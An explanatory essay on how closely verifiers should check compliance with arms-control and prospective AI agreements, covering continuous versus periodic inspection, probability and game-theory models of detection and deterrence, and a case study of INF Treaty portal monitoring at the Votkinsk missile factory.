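# Continuous monitoring and periodic inspection: how closely to check compliance with an agreement

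## What a verifier can watch, and how often

Treaties that limit weapons depend on verification, which is how each side finds out whether the other is keeping its word. So would the international agreements on artificial intelligence that researchers have begun to sketch. Anyone who designs verification has to decide how closely to look. Suppose a state has promised to stop building a certain missile at a certain factory. The other side could station inspectors at the factory gate day and night, all year, to examine whatever leaves. Or it could send a team two or three times a year to walk through the factory and check the records. Inspectors at the gate would miss very little that goes out, but they are expensive, and the host has to put up with a constant foreign presence. A visiting team costs less and bothers the host less, but it leaves the factory unwatched for most of the year.

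In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues use "prover" for the party that tries to demonstrate its compliance and "verifier" for the party that examines the evidence. A prover may be a state or a company; a verifier may be another state, an international body or an outside assessor. Under many agreements, each side is both prover and verifier. A verifier can learn some things without asking, from satellite photographs or spies, and Harack and colleagues call these methods unilateral. Cooperative verification needs the prover's active help. The choice between continuous monitoring and periodic inspection arises mainly in cooperative verification, because the prover has to agree to the schedule.

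Continuous monitoring is observation without planned gaps, by resident inspectors or by instruments that record all the time. Periodic inspection consists of visits on fixed or random dates, with the verifier absent in between. How much those absences matter depends on detection delay and breakout time. Detection delay is the time from the start of a violation until the verifier learns of it. Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation until learning of it would be too late, for instance because the prover has already built a bomb. The verifier wants detection delay to be shorter than breakout time, and can use simple probability theory to work out how many visits that takes.

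### From the annual visit to the resident inspector

In a 1985 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Krass arranged monitoring techniques on a scale from satellites and other remote sensing to unlimited on-site inspection, which he considered the most intrusive. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, has separate names for many of the intermediate steps in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022).

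A site with very little nuclear material receives at most one routine inspection a year. Larger sites receive more, and the agency normally gives them notice of at least 24 hours if they handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week in other cases. A week is long enough to hide a good deal, so the agency can shorten the notice (a short-notice inspection), give none (an unannounced inspection) or choose the date by chance (a random inspection). A random date stops the prover from planning around the calendar, even if it still gets a day's notice. Unannounced inspections don't prevent such planning if they always fall in the first week of March, because the prover can predict them.

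At plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA combines continuous monitoring with periodic inspection. The operator files its production figures in a secure electronic mailbox, as often as daily, before it knows whether inspectors are coming. Inspectors who visit on a given day can check that day's figures, and a few visits can give the IAEA confidence in the figures for material transferred on all the days when nobody came.

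In a challenge inspection, the verifier demands to visit a site of its choosing because it believes something is wrong there. The IAEA's nearest equivalent is the special inspection, which it may carry out after consulting the state if its information is inadequate. Such rights can be hard to use. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) described the procedure under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force. A state that wants an on-site inspection must produce evidence, some of it perhaps sensitive, and persuade 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council. If it fails, it may have to pay for the preparations and may temporarily lose its right to request inspections. Under those terms, challenge inspections are more useful as a threat than as a way to monitor compliance.

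Continuous monitoring takes several forms. When committees of the US Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment in 1989 to study how to monitor a missile treaty, one committee listed on-site inspections, manned monitoring of perimeters and portals, and unmanned monitoring as separate techniques. Portal monitoring means checking everything that leaves a site through its exits without watching what happens inside, as the crew at the missile factory does. Unmanned monitoring uses cameras, seals and detectors. The AI industry's counterpart to the resident inspector is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its staff and systems.

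Specialists disagree about what "continuous" means. The IAEA's "continuous inspection" may or may not involve an inspector who is always on the premises. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost, 2000) examines ways to check that nobody has put warheads back on disarmed Russian missiles, and it calls monitoring continuous if someone looks at each silo more often than every 12 hours. Twelve hours is its rough estimate of the time a crew needs to reload a missile. By this definition, monitoring is continuous when no gap between checks is long enough for a violation to take place, so monthly visits would qualify if a violation took more than a month.

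### Coverage, timeliness and depth

The word "continuous" is confusing partly because it covers three properties, and monitoring can have one without the others. Coverage is whether the record includes every moment, timeliness is when the verifier sees the record, and depth is what the record shows when someone examines it.

A camera may film a storage hall continuously while inspectors collect the footage only every three months. If somebody removes a container the day after a collection, the inspectors will learn of it almost three months later, or later still if they are slow to review the footage. That is soon enough if the violation needs a year to achieve its purpose, but if it needs only three weeks, the footage can only show the inspectors what has already happened.

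Where the state agrees, the IAEA shortens the wait for data by having its instruments send it to headquarters or a regional office. The data include whether the equipment is working and whether anyone has interfered with it, which the agency calls state of health. Without this information, a camera that failed in its first week would leave a gap of nearly three months that nobody would discover until the next collection. The agency also has near-real-time systems, in which software compares the operator's declarations with the instrument readings. Once the two agree, the operator is told that it may go ahead with a step that is hard to undo, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel.

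If a prover will not accept a live feed, a cryptographic commitment offers a compromise. The prover keeps the record but immediately gives the verifier a short digital fingerprint of it. If the verifier later obtains the record, it can use the fingerprint to check that nobody has altered the record since. The verifier then has full coverage, though with a delay, but no guarantee that the record was truthful when the prover made it.

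The depth of monitoring is separate from its frequency. A radiation detector at a gateway registers nuclear material that passes through. It can run all year and transmit each reading immediately, but it can't show the verifier what people do with the material indoors or detect a blueprint carried past it in a briefcase. Specialists who spend two days inside the building, with the right to take samples, learn far more about those two days but observe nothing during the other 363.

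A record with little detail may be enough if it covers what the verifier needs to know. On some research reactors, the IAEA measures only the temperature and flow of the coolant. From these it calculates the reactor's power to determine whether the reactor could have produced substantial amounts of material for a weapon, while keeping the operator's experiments private.

In practice, verifiers combine thorough inspections with simpler instruments that stay in place between visits. Inspectors measure an item thoroughly once and put a seal on it. As long as the seal stays intact, they have continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the item is and what has happened to it since they last verified it, and they need not measure it again on the next visit. A simple seal, a wire loop closed by a tag with unique markings, can show that somebody has opened it but not when. Seals with a battery-powered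 circuit log each opening and closing. A broken seal proves little by itself, because people also break seals by accident or in an emergency. The IAEA settles doubtful cases by measuring the material again, which is possible only if there is still something to measure.

### Traces that outlast the act

How much a gap in coverage matters depends on what a violation leaves behind. If someone removes a drum of uranium, an inspector who arrives a month later can still discover the loss by counting the drums. The prover may try to hide the loss during the inspection. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another plant until the inspection ends. The agency sometimes inspects several plants at once to counter such borrowing.

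Some activities leave unintended traces. An inspector who wipes a surface with a clean cotton cloth may pick up particles a few thousandths of a millimetre across, whose composition can reveal what people handled in that room in the past. But a computer that has finished a forbidden calculation and gone back to permitted work may look to a visitor exactly as it did before, unless some log survives.

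Edenburn and Trost compared warhead counts with satellite images for 154 SS-18 missiles without warheads, assuming that Russia could secretly reload eight a day. Inspectors who have a silo opened and count the warheads will find a reloaded missile whether the crew did the work yesterday or a year ago, so once all the missiles have been reloaded, the next count is practically certain to reveal the scheme. A satellite has to photograph the crew at work, because afterwards it can see only a closed door. To have a 90 per cent chance of discovering the scheme before 30 missiles were ready, the verifier would need roughly 2,000 warhead counts a year or roughly 9,000 satellite images.

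A verifier will eventually discover a violation that leaves lasting traces, but with too few visits the discovery may come too late. Edenburn and Trost estimate that with only ten warhead counts a year, the chance of detecting a violation before all 154 missiles were ready would be a little under 25 per cent.

Random timing helps only slightly when an activity leaves traces that inspectors can find afterwards, but it is essential when they must catch the activity in progress, because a prover that knows the schedule will work between inspections. For example, a satellite that passes over every 20 hours leaves a predictable gap long enough for a 12-hour job, so Edenburn and Trost estimated that the verifier would need two satellites.

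Inspectors can detect a brief act that happens between visits if it leaves a record. A tamper-resistant sensor on a silo door registers any opening and stores the record until an inspector reads it. Nobody can load warheads through a closed door, so an undisturbed sensor that shows no openings is as good as a count. Reading sensors is also much quicker, since one full-time team could visit 2,342 silos a year to read them, against 639 to count warheads. Cameras and seals work on the same principle. However, all these instruments stay at the prover's site for months, so the verifier has to be confident that nobody there can fool them.

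### Assurance, intrusiveness, cost and acceptability

Four quantities are enough to compare verification arrangements for missile factories with those for data centres: assurance, intrusiveness, cost and political acceptability. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), Baker drew lessons from nuclear treaties for agreements on AI and asked for methods that preserve privacy, are secure and have an acceptable cost. Edenburn and Trost listed effectiveness, cost, errors, robustness and acceptability, and treated intrusiveness as part of acceptability.

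Assurance is the verifier's justified confidence that it would detect a violation within the breakout time. Part of it can be quantified. When the IAEA checks a sample of items from a larger stock, for example, it commonly aims for a 20, 50 or 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. The agency also expects better detection to do more to deter a prover who is tempted to cheat, but it concedes that deterrence is essentially impossible to quantify.

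Intrusiveness is what the prover has to reveal or interrupt beyond the fact being checked. Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which information that proves compliance can also make the prover more vulnerable, and fear of this explains many refusals of access. A contributor to War on the Rocks describes the same problem in AI, where added assurance may expose something of strategic value, while limiting that exposure leaves some doubt. Managed access eases the tension with rules that let inspectors check a claim while unrelated secrets stay covered or locked away. In the IAEA's version, a state may ask for such rules to protect commercial or weapons-related information, provided that inspectors can still do what credible assurance requires.

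Continuous monitoring often intrudes more than occasional visits, but intrusiveness depends more on how much detail the verifier sees than on how much of the time it is watching. A sensor that records only the movement of a door can run for years and reveal less than an inspector would learn in one afternoon with the silo open. The IAEA lists reduced intrusion among the advantages of its unattended instruments, and Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) suggest that advances in remote monitoring could make verifying nuclear disarmament more robust, less intrusive and possibly cheaper.

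Cost does not rise steadily with frequency either. Edenburn and Trost estimated that watching all 154 silos continuously would cost $44.9 million a year with teams of inspectors, $9.0 million with unmanned aircraft and $3.6 million with door sensors that report by satellite. They estimated that a single warhead count would cost $142,000, mostly for travel and preparation, but that a full-time team could do the same job for under $10,000 a silo. The prover also pays, and the US Congressional Budget Office's *Costs of Treaty Verification and Compliance* (1990) included the expense of escorting foreign inspectors. Cost can also change what states ask for. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), some of the differences between the New START missile treaty and its predecessor came from a wish to reduce cost and complexity.

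Political acceptability is whether both sides will agree to an arrangement and keep agreeing to it. It depends on the other three quantities, but adding them up will not predict it. Krass, in his study for SIPRI, noted that three American administrations had judged Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements to be excellent and that a fourth rejected the agreements on the same evidence. He argued that disputes about verification are often really about whether to have arms control at all, and that a verifier that seeks certainty through ever deeper intrusion will eventually defeat its own purpose. Acceptability also depends on familiarity. In Edenburn and Trost's comparison, door sensors were cheaper than warhead counts and revealed less, but warhead counts had a precedent in a treaty that both governments had already signed.

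## How the interval between inspections affects detection and deterrence

Suppose a prover needs 10 days to complete a violation (the breakout time), inspectors visit every 30 days, and each visit is certain to find a violation that is under way. From these numbers we can work out how much a verifier gains by visiting more often, making its visits unpredictable or sending better inspectors, and at what point it would do better to stay on the site.

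### Scheduled visits and random visits

A prover that knows the schedule starts just after a visit and finishes on day 10, but the inspectors don't return until day 30. The verifier has no chance of detecting the violation in time, and would still have none if the visits were 11 days apart. If the visits are less than 10 days apart, which takes 37 visits a year, at least one must fall within the 10-day breakout time, and the chance of detecting the violation in time rises to 100 per cent.

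A verifier that cannot make 37 visits can keep its dates secret, but this helps only if the prover cannot use past visits to predict the next one. Suppose the verifier makes one visit in each 30-day period, on a day chosen at random. If the inspectors come on day 5, the prover knows that they will not return for the next 25 days, and it needs only 10. The verifier has to make a visit tomorrow equally likely whether the last one was yesterday or three months ago. Statisticians call such visits memoryless. The verifier could produce them by rolling a 30-sided die every morning and sending a team whenever it came up 1. In *Statistical Constraints* (2014), a sample inspection timetable has to pass a statistical test for this property, so that the chance of an inspection does not depend on how many have already taken place.

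If visits average one every 30 days and are equally likely at any moment, regardless of when the last one occurred, the probability of no visit in a given 10-day period is exp(−10/30), or about 72 per cent. The verifier therefore has a 28 per cent chance of detecting the violation in time, whatever day the prover chooses to start.

Real inspectors miss things. Let v be the average number of visits a day, p the chance that a visit finds a violation under way, and B the breakout time in days. If each visit succeeds or fails independently of the others, then

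chance of timely detection = 1 − exp(−v × p × B).

Inspectors who find only half of violations (p = 0.5) reduce the chance of detection from 28 to about 15 per cent. Because this chance depends only on the product of v, p and B, halving either the breakout time or p means inspectors must visit twice as often to keep the chance the same. This is why the IAEA visits some kinds of nuclear material much more often than others.

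If a violation takes 10 days and every visit during that time would detect it, a 90 per cent chance of timely detection requires an average of about 2.3 visits in those 10 days. That is 84 visits a year, or about one every four days. Inspectors who miss half of violations would need 168 visits a year. The table gives the chance of timely detection, in per cent, against a prover that needs 10 days and starts at the moment that suits it best.

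| Visits a year | Known schedule, perfect visits | Random dates, perfect visits | Known schedule, half missed | Random dates, half missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 15 |
| 37 | 100 | 64 | 50 | 40 |
| 84 | 100 | 90 | 75 | 68 |
| 168 | 100 | 99 | 94 | 90 |

If each visit takes two days, a team that makes 84 visits a year spends 168 days on the site, and a team that makes 168 visits spends 336. At some point it is simpler to house the inspectors on the site. It may also be cheaper, as Edenburn and Trost estimated for warhead counts.

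The table also shows that random dates are worse than a known schedule once the verifier can make a visit within every breakout period. Random timing only partly makes up for visits the verifier cannot make, since about one interval in 20 will be longer than 90 days. The comparison assumes that the prover cannot stop work and clear away the evidence before a visit it expects.

Random inspection dates do not shorten the average detection delay. A prover that starts a violation just after a scheduled visit goes undetected for 30 days, which is also the average delay under memoryless visits that average one every 30 days. The random dates only spread the delays out, so that some fall below 10 days. This helps the verifier because there is a deadline on day 10, but it might have no value without a deadline.

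### When the risk of discovery deters

A 28 per cent chance of detection sounds poor, but it may be enough to put the prover off. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a violation if the prover expects to gain less by violating than by complying. Let G be the prover's gain from a violation that nobody detects in time, L its loss if the verifier catches it, and P the chance of timely detection. If complying is worth zero, a violation is worth on average

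(1 − P) × G − P × L,

which is negative when P is greater than G/(G + L).

If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold is 20 per cent. Twelve perfect random visits a year are enough to deter the prover, because they have a 28 per cent chance of detecting a violation. The same number of visits on a known schedule would not deter it. If inspectors miss half of violations, twelve random visits have only a 15 per cent chance of detection, which is too low. The verifier could restore deterrence by increasing the number of visits to 17 or by raising the penalty to more than five and a half times the gain.

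Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, derive the same threshold for people who risk a fine. In their model an inspection may fail to catch an offender, so P is the chance of an inspection multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. They also recount an argument by Tsebelis that heavier penalties may not reduce crime. If inspectors decide each time whether an inspection is worth the trouble, a heavier penalty lets them inspect less, and in equilibrium people offend as often as before. A heavier penalty therefore reduces offending only if the verifier keeps inspecting even when there seems to be nothing to find.

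Under this condition, a late discovery counts as no discovery. That is reasonable if the violation gives the prover something that nobody can take back, such as a working bomb. In other cases the verifier can still impose sanctions on day 30, and if the prover would lose more than G from them, a known schedule also deters the prover.

But nobody can measure G or L, and they may differ greatly between provers. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish technical parameters, such as the chance that an inspection finds a violation, from political ones, which express the prover's gains and losses. A planner who assumes that the prover will cheat, and wants to detect it as early as possible, needs only the technical parameters, but anyone who claims that inspections will deter the prover must also estimate the political ones. For a government that believes its survival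 depends on a weapon, the loss from being found out might be only a quarter of the gain. The threshold is then 80 per cent, and the verifier would need 59 perfect random visits a year to reach it.

### Inspection games

Many agreements allow the verifier a fixed number of visits, and a prover that counts them knows how many are left. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, treated this as a game. The verifier must spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods, or over a series of events such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The prover can violate the agreement in at most one period, and the verifier catches the violation only by inspecting in that period.

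The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. The verifier scores +1 if it catches a violation, −1 if it misses one and 0 if there is none, and the prover scores the opposite. We can solve the game by starting with the second period. If the verifier has already used its inspection and the prover has not yet violated, the prover will violate because it can't be caught, and the verifier scores −1. If the verifier still has its inspection, it will use it, so the prover complies and both score 0. This gives the verifier the following scores for the choices in period one.

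| | Prover complies in period one | Prover violates in period one |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier inspects in period one | −1 | +1 |
| Verifier saves its inspection | 0 | −1 |

Suppose the verifier inspects in period one with probability p. If the prover violates at once, the verifier's average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the prover waits, the verifier's average score is −p. The verifier does best by making these two scores equal, which gives p = 1/3 and an average score of −1/3. At any other probability, the prover has a choice that leaves the verifier worse off. At p = 1/2, for example, the prover would wait, and the verifier would average −1/2.

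The prover's best strategy is also to violate in period one with probability 1/3. If both sides play this way, then on average, out of every nine games, the verifier catches a violation in one and misses a violation in four, and the prover never violates in the other four. The verifier inspects early less than half the time because saving the inspection fully protects the last period, which inspecting early would leave unprotected.

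Dresher gave the value of the game for any number of periods and inspections. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, worked out how often the verifier should inspect. With one inspection in 12 months, the verifier should choose each of the first 11 months with probability 1/13 and the last with probability 2/13. Its average score is then −0.85, which rises to −0.55 with three inspections and −0.18 with six.

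Von Stengel also considered a prover that can commit several violations with different rewards. A prover that steals nuclear material in small amounts, for instance, may gain most from the theft that gives it enough for a bomb. Von Stengel proved that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the verifier's best probability of inspecting in each period depends only on how many periods and inspections remain. The verifier can therefore follow the same plan without knowing whether the prover committed violations in periods when nobody inspected.

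He also changed the verifier's payoffs to reflect that in reality both sides usually prefer compliance, since a violation means that the agreement has failed. If the verifier scores −1/2 for a caught violation in the two-period game, instead of the 1 it scores in Dresher's version, and the two sides choose in secret, the prover now violates in period one with probability 2/3, and the verifier's average score falls to −2/3.

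The verifier can do better by announcing the probability that it will inspect. Von Stengel, following earlier work by Maschler, considers a verifier that publicly commits to inspecting with probability 1/3 and decides using a roulette wheel or another device whose odds the prover can check. The prover then gains nothing by violating in period one, and would lose by violating if the probability were very slightly higher, so it complies. The verifier's average score rises to −1/3. The commitment helps because it binds the verifier to inspect a prover that it expects to comply. Without it, the verifier would be tempted to save the inspection, and the prover would know that.

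The prover complies only as long as inspections remain. In the two-period game, the wheel has a one in three chance of landing on an early inspection, after which the prover violates freely. Any agreement with an annual quota has the same weakness once the verifier has used up its visits. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspection and use a public randomising device. If each day's draw were independent, the visits would be memoryless, as described above, and would never run out.

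### When a predictable date is good enough

Avenhaus and Krieger divide inspection games into two families. In "critical time" games, the verifier wins if it detects the violation before a deadline, as in the example with a 10-day breakout time. In "playing for time" games, there is no deadline, and the prover gains a little more each day until detection. They trace both ideas to the IAEA's statement of its purpose, which includes "timely detection" and deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

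In *Playing for time* (2005), Avenhaus and Canty analysed a contest of the second kind, allowing for inspectors who miss violations or raise false alarms. In the simplest version, an inspector visits once during the year, and a full stocktaking at the end of the year is certain to reveal any violation. If the inspector never misses a violation, the best date for the visit is the middle of the year. The prover can then start a violation on 1 January or just after the visit, and either way it goes undetected for six months.

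If the visit misses half of violations, the best date moves earlier, to the end of April. A prover that starts violating on 1 January is then equally likely to go undetected for four months or 12, an average of eight. One that starts just after the visit also goes undetected for eight months, until the stocktaking, so the prover gains nothing from knowing the date in advance. Avenhaus and Krieger see no advantage in drawing a random date around the end of April. This would change the spread of the delays but not their average, and only the average matters in this game. The prover complies if the sanction would outweigh its gain from eight months of undetected violation. With a second visit of the same quality, the best dates are the ends of March and June, and the sanction has to outweigh only six months' gain.

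These results are sensitive to small changes in the rules. If the prover has to fix its starting date at the beginning of the year, instead of waiting to see when the inspectors come, the verifier does best to choose its inspection dates at random. In an article on the practical uses of such models, Avenhaus uses inspections over time to show how strongly the best strategy depends on the assumptions.

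The economists Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, modelled a firm whose customers pay according to its reputation for quality, and a regulator that can discover the quality only through costly inspections. If the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working hard, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. Fixed dates would encourage "window dressing", in which the firm makes an effort before each inspection and relaxes afterwards. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect on fixed dates, because a random visit may come so soon after the last one that there is little new to learn. The paper compares the random policy to restaurant hygiene inspections and the fixed one to the checks that American aircraft undergo every 400 to 600 flight hours.

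A regulator that wants both should combine them. After each inspection, a firm gets a "holiday" of fixed length, during which it is not inspected. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others into a pool from which it draws at random. A treaty verifier should be careful with this advice, because a prover with a breakout time of 10 days could break out during a 10-day holiday. A holiday of a few weeks does little harm if the breakout time is a year.

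Window dressing is a concern in AI as well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a predictable schedule may give a developer time to choose which documents to present and influence how its staff behave. The paper considers unannounced spot checks, which are already standard in food hygiene and drug manufacturing, and reviews that follow a change in risk. It suggests that regular reviews could provide a baseline for both.

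Other models also favour random inspections in some conditions and predictable ones in others. Wong (2022), in *Dynamic Monitoring Design*, models an employer that chooses both how to monitor and whom to keep on, and finds that the best monitoring produces rare signals at random moments. To secure lasting effort, these signals bring bad news and lead to immediate dismissal. But Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that regular, predictable inspections are best when the verifier also wants the other side to report its own lapses. The inspections stop while a reported lapse lasts and resume afterwards. Lazear, cited by Varas and colleagues, concluded that monitoring should be predictable if it is very costly and random otherwise. This fits the deterrence threshold, because a handful of random visits may leave the risk below 20 per cent on every day of the year and so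 deter nothing, whereas the same visits on announced dates at least secure compliance on those dates.

Whether a distant inspection deters cheating also depends on whether the prover is likely to still be there when the inspectors arrive. A bank that neglects its risk controls may collapse before a distant audit, so its managers worry little about that audit and much more about one that might come tomorrow. An entrepreneur who pockets an investor's money delays the success that would have ended the project. This makes the entrepreneur more likely to still be there at the next audit, so a fixed audit date is a credible threat. A state that needs only 10 days to break out is more like the bank, because it will have finished before a distant inspection.

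### False alarms

Looking more often also increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose that each look has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing one, independently of the others. With four looks a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁴, or 0.4 per cent. With daily looks it is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 per cent. An instrument that took an independent reading every hour would average about nine false alarms a year.

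False alarms cause problems even if everyone responds to them calmly. If the verifier thinks the prover has a 1 in 100 chance of cheating in a given year, then with daily checks a false alarm is about 30 times as likely as a real violation. After a few false alarms, the verifier may be slow to believe a real one, and a prover that has had to answer several false accusations may want to renegotiate the agreement.

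The verifier can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it raises an alarm. If it checks daily and wants to bring the yearly risk of a false alarm down to 1 per cent, it has to cut the risk for each check from 0.1 to about 0.003 per cent. It then misses more violations. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that the chance of a miss generally approaches certainty as the chance of a false alarm approaches zero.

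How much the stricter standard reduces detection depends on how clear the signal is. Suppose that a violation raises a sensor's reading by three standard deviations of its ordinary random fluctuation. The sensor detects the violation on 46 per cent of days with the looser standard, but on only 15 per cent with the stricter one. Over a breakout time of 10 days, the chance of at least one genuine alarm falls from more than 99 per cent to about 80 per cent. Daily monitoring is still very useful at that level, but only if the errors are independent from day to day. Ten readings are hardly better than one if a dirty lens hides the violation every day.

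A better solution may be to check each alarm by a different method before accusing anyone. If the second check also has a 0.1 per cent chance of error, independent of the first, the risk of a false accusation in a year of daily looks drops to about 0.04 per cent. Instruments can provide the daily looks, and inspectors can travel only when there is an alarm. But the investigation uses up part of the breakout time. If a team needs four days to arrive and reach a conclusion, the instruments have to detect a 10-day violation within its first six days.

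Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, asked whether false alarms should influence the dates of two unannounced visits to a nuclear plant. They concluded that planners can ignore false alarms when choosing dates, although clearing them up may cause technical and organisational problems. This conclusion depends on the loss from a false alarm being small compared with what the operator could gain by cheating. In their numerical example the loss is fairly large, and the first visit comes about two months into the year, rather than three months in as it would without false alarms. False alarms also make deterrence harder in their model. An honest operator still suffers losses from them, so compliance is worth less to it and the verifier needs a larger sanction to keep it honest.

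### Hidden sites, tampering and a verifier that does not act

All these calculations assume that the verifier is visiting the right place. A prover with a secret second site will compare the risks and cheat where they are lower. If satellites and informants give the verifier a 10 per cent chance of discovering work at the secret site in time, the deterrence condition should use 10 per cent, even if the verifier visits the declared site 84 times a year. If deterring the prover takes a 20 per cent chance of detection, it will cheat. Extra visits to the declared site are useful until the prover would rather cheat elsewhere. After that, the verifier would do better to spend its money searching for hidden sites.

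Dresher warned in 1962 that the prover might also tamper with the items from which the inspector draws a sample. Tampering does more damage than inspectors' ordinary carelessness because it can defeat every visit in the same way. Inspectors who miss half of violations by chance can make up for it by visiting more often, and 84 random visits a year give them a 68 per cent chance of timely detection. If the prover instead has a method of concealment that has an even chance of working, and that fools every inspector if it does, the same 84 visits give only a 45 per cent chance, and no number of visits can raise it above 50. To do better, the verifier needs a different kind of inspection, or a way to make sure that its instruments and samples are genuine.

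A verifier that detects the violation in time may still do nothing about it, because governments may find the evidence ambiguous or have other reasons to avoid a quarrel. In his study for SIPRI, Krass wrote of a wide gap between technical capabilities and political will, and observed that technical progress is essentially permanent while political progress can reverse almost overnight. If a verifier that detects the violation acts on it with probability w, and the prover otherwise keeps its gain, then deterrence requires P × w to exceed G/(G + L). With monthly random visits and a loss four times the gain, the prover complies only if it believes that the chance of a response is greater than about 71 per cent. If detection were certain, a chance of just over 20 per cent would be enough, but no amount of monitoring will deter a prover that thinks the chance is below 20 per cent.

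## Missile factories: resident inspectors under the INF Treaty and START, and none under New START

From July 1988 to December 2009, American inspectors lived outside the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, and checked what came out of it. The United States and Russia then signed New START, which provided for no resident inspectors at the factory and gave each side up to 18 short visits a year to the other's nuclear bases and facilities. The two governments therefore tried both continuous monitoring and periodic inspection on missiles from the same factory.

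### Two missiles that looked alike

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had three years from 1 June 1988 and could never build such missiles again (NTI, *INF Treaty Text*, 1987). The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20 missiles, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the American inspection agency.

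The ban on production was harder to check because the Soviet Union planned to keep building the SS-25, a similar missile with a longer range that the treaty allowed, at Votkinsk, where it had also assembled the SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the same history, the two missiles had similar-looking first stages, came in canisters of about the same size and weight, and left the factory in similar railcars. The main difference was inside the canister, where the SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 metres long, and the SS-25 had three, the second 3.07 metres long. The Americans feared that the Soviet Union would ship an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister, and to rule that out they had to detect a 20-centimetre difference in the length of the second stage while the canister was closed.

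Inspectors also had to be at the factory when a missile left. A railcar passes through a gate in minutes, and a mobile missile can then go almost anywhere, so a team that visited a month later would find no trace of it. The treaty's ordinary inspections covered missile bases and support sites but not production plants. The negotiators therefore gave each side the right to keep up to 30 inspectors at the gate of one factory, day and night, for 13 years.

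Ordinary inspections ran for the same 13 years, with a quota of 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. A team of up to ten people named the site it wanted to see only after reaching the country, and the host had to get the team there within nine hours. The quota could shrink because there was less and less to count, but portal monitoring could not be reduced, since the factory could build a banned missile as easily in the thirteenth year as in the first. However, both sides would lose the right to portal monitoring if, after the second year, neither had assembled a lookalike missile for 12 months.

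### How the inspectors checked a shipment

The inspectors worked from a compound of about two and a half acres, 50 yards from the main exit, and never entered the factory. They followed the treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists has published. Large shipments left by one main gate. The site could have no more than two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft could land inside the fence only in an emergency. The Americans also patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter from the first day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

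First, before a shipment reached the gate, the factory had to tell the inspectors whether the shipment was large and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or the longest stage of one, and whether it did contain a missile of that size. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle to check that the factory had declared all the large ones. If a vehicle was too small or too light, they had to let it go without looking further.

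If the factory declared that a large vehicle held no missile, the inspectors could look for containers or covered objects big enough to hide one, and the factory had to prove that any they found were harmless. Colonel George Connell, one of the first two American commanders, told the Boston Globe that "everything is suspect", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

If the factory declared a missile, the inspectors measured the outside of the canister and then X-rayed the contents with CargoScan, a large machine through which a cable pulled the whole railcar. CargoScan measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which was enough to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also choose a missile and have its canister opened. They looked at the missile inside its canister, with Soviet escorts present.

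Eight openings would have been a weak check by themselves. If the factory had shipped 80 missiles in a year (an invented figure) and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have had a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If ten of the 80 were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would have been 67 per cent. CargoScan could examine all 80, and the openings were a safeguard in case someone had found a way to fool it.

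Although the monitoring ran all year, it revealed little. The Americans learned how many SS-25s the factory shipped and the dimensions of the stages, and they occasionally saw part of a missile through the end of its canister, but they did not see how the factory built it. They also learned nothing about other factories, so the United States would have needed satellites or spies to discover a secret plant assembling SS-20s.

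### The second gate, in Utah

The United States did not build a lookalike missile, so Soviet inspectors had no equivalent problem to solve. For reciprocity, the treaty gave them a post at Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. The first Soviet team of 22 started work on 5 July 1988. Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out of the plant each week. The inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to look for cargo more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. At the end of 1989 the two governments reduced the length limit to 3.25 metres.

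The Soviet post at Magna, Utah, probably did more to make the American post at Votkinsk acceptable than to detect violations. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders regularly flew to Utah to see it for themselves. Each government had a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, because its own inspectors lived under the same rules.

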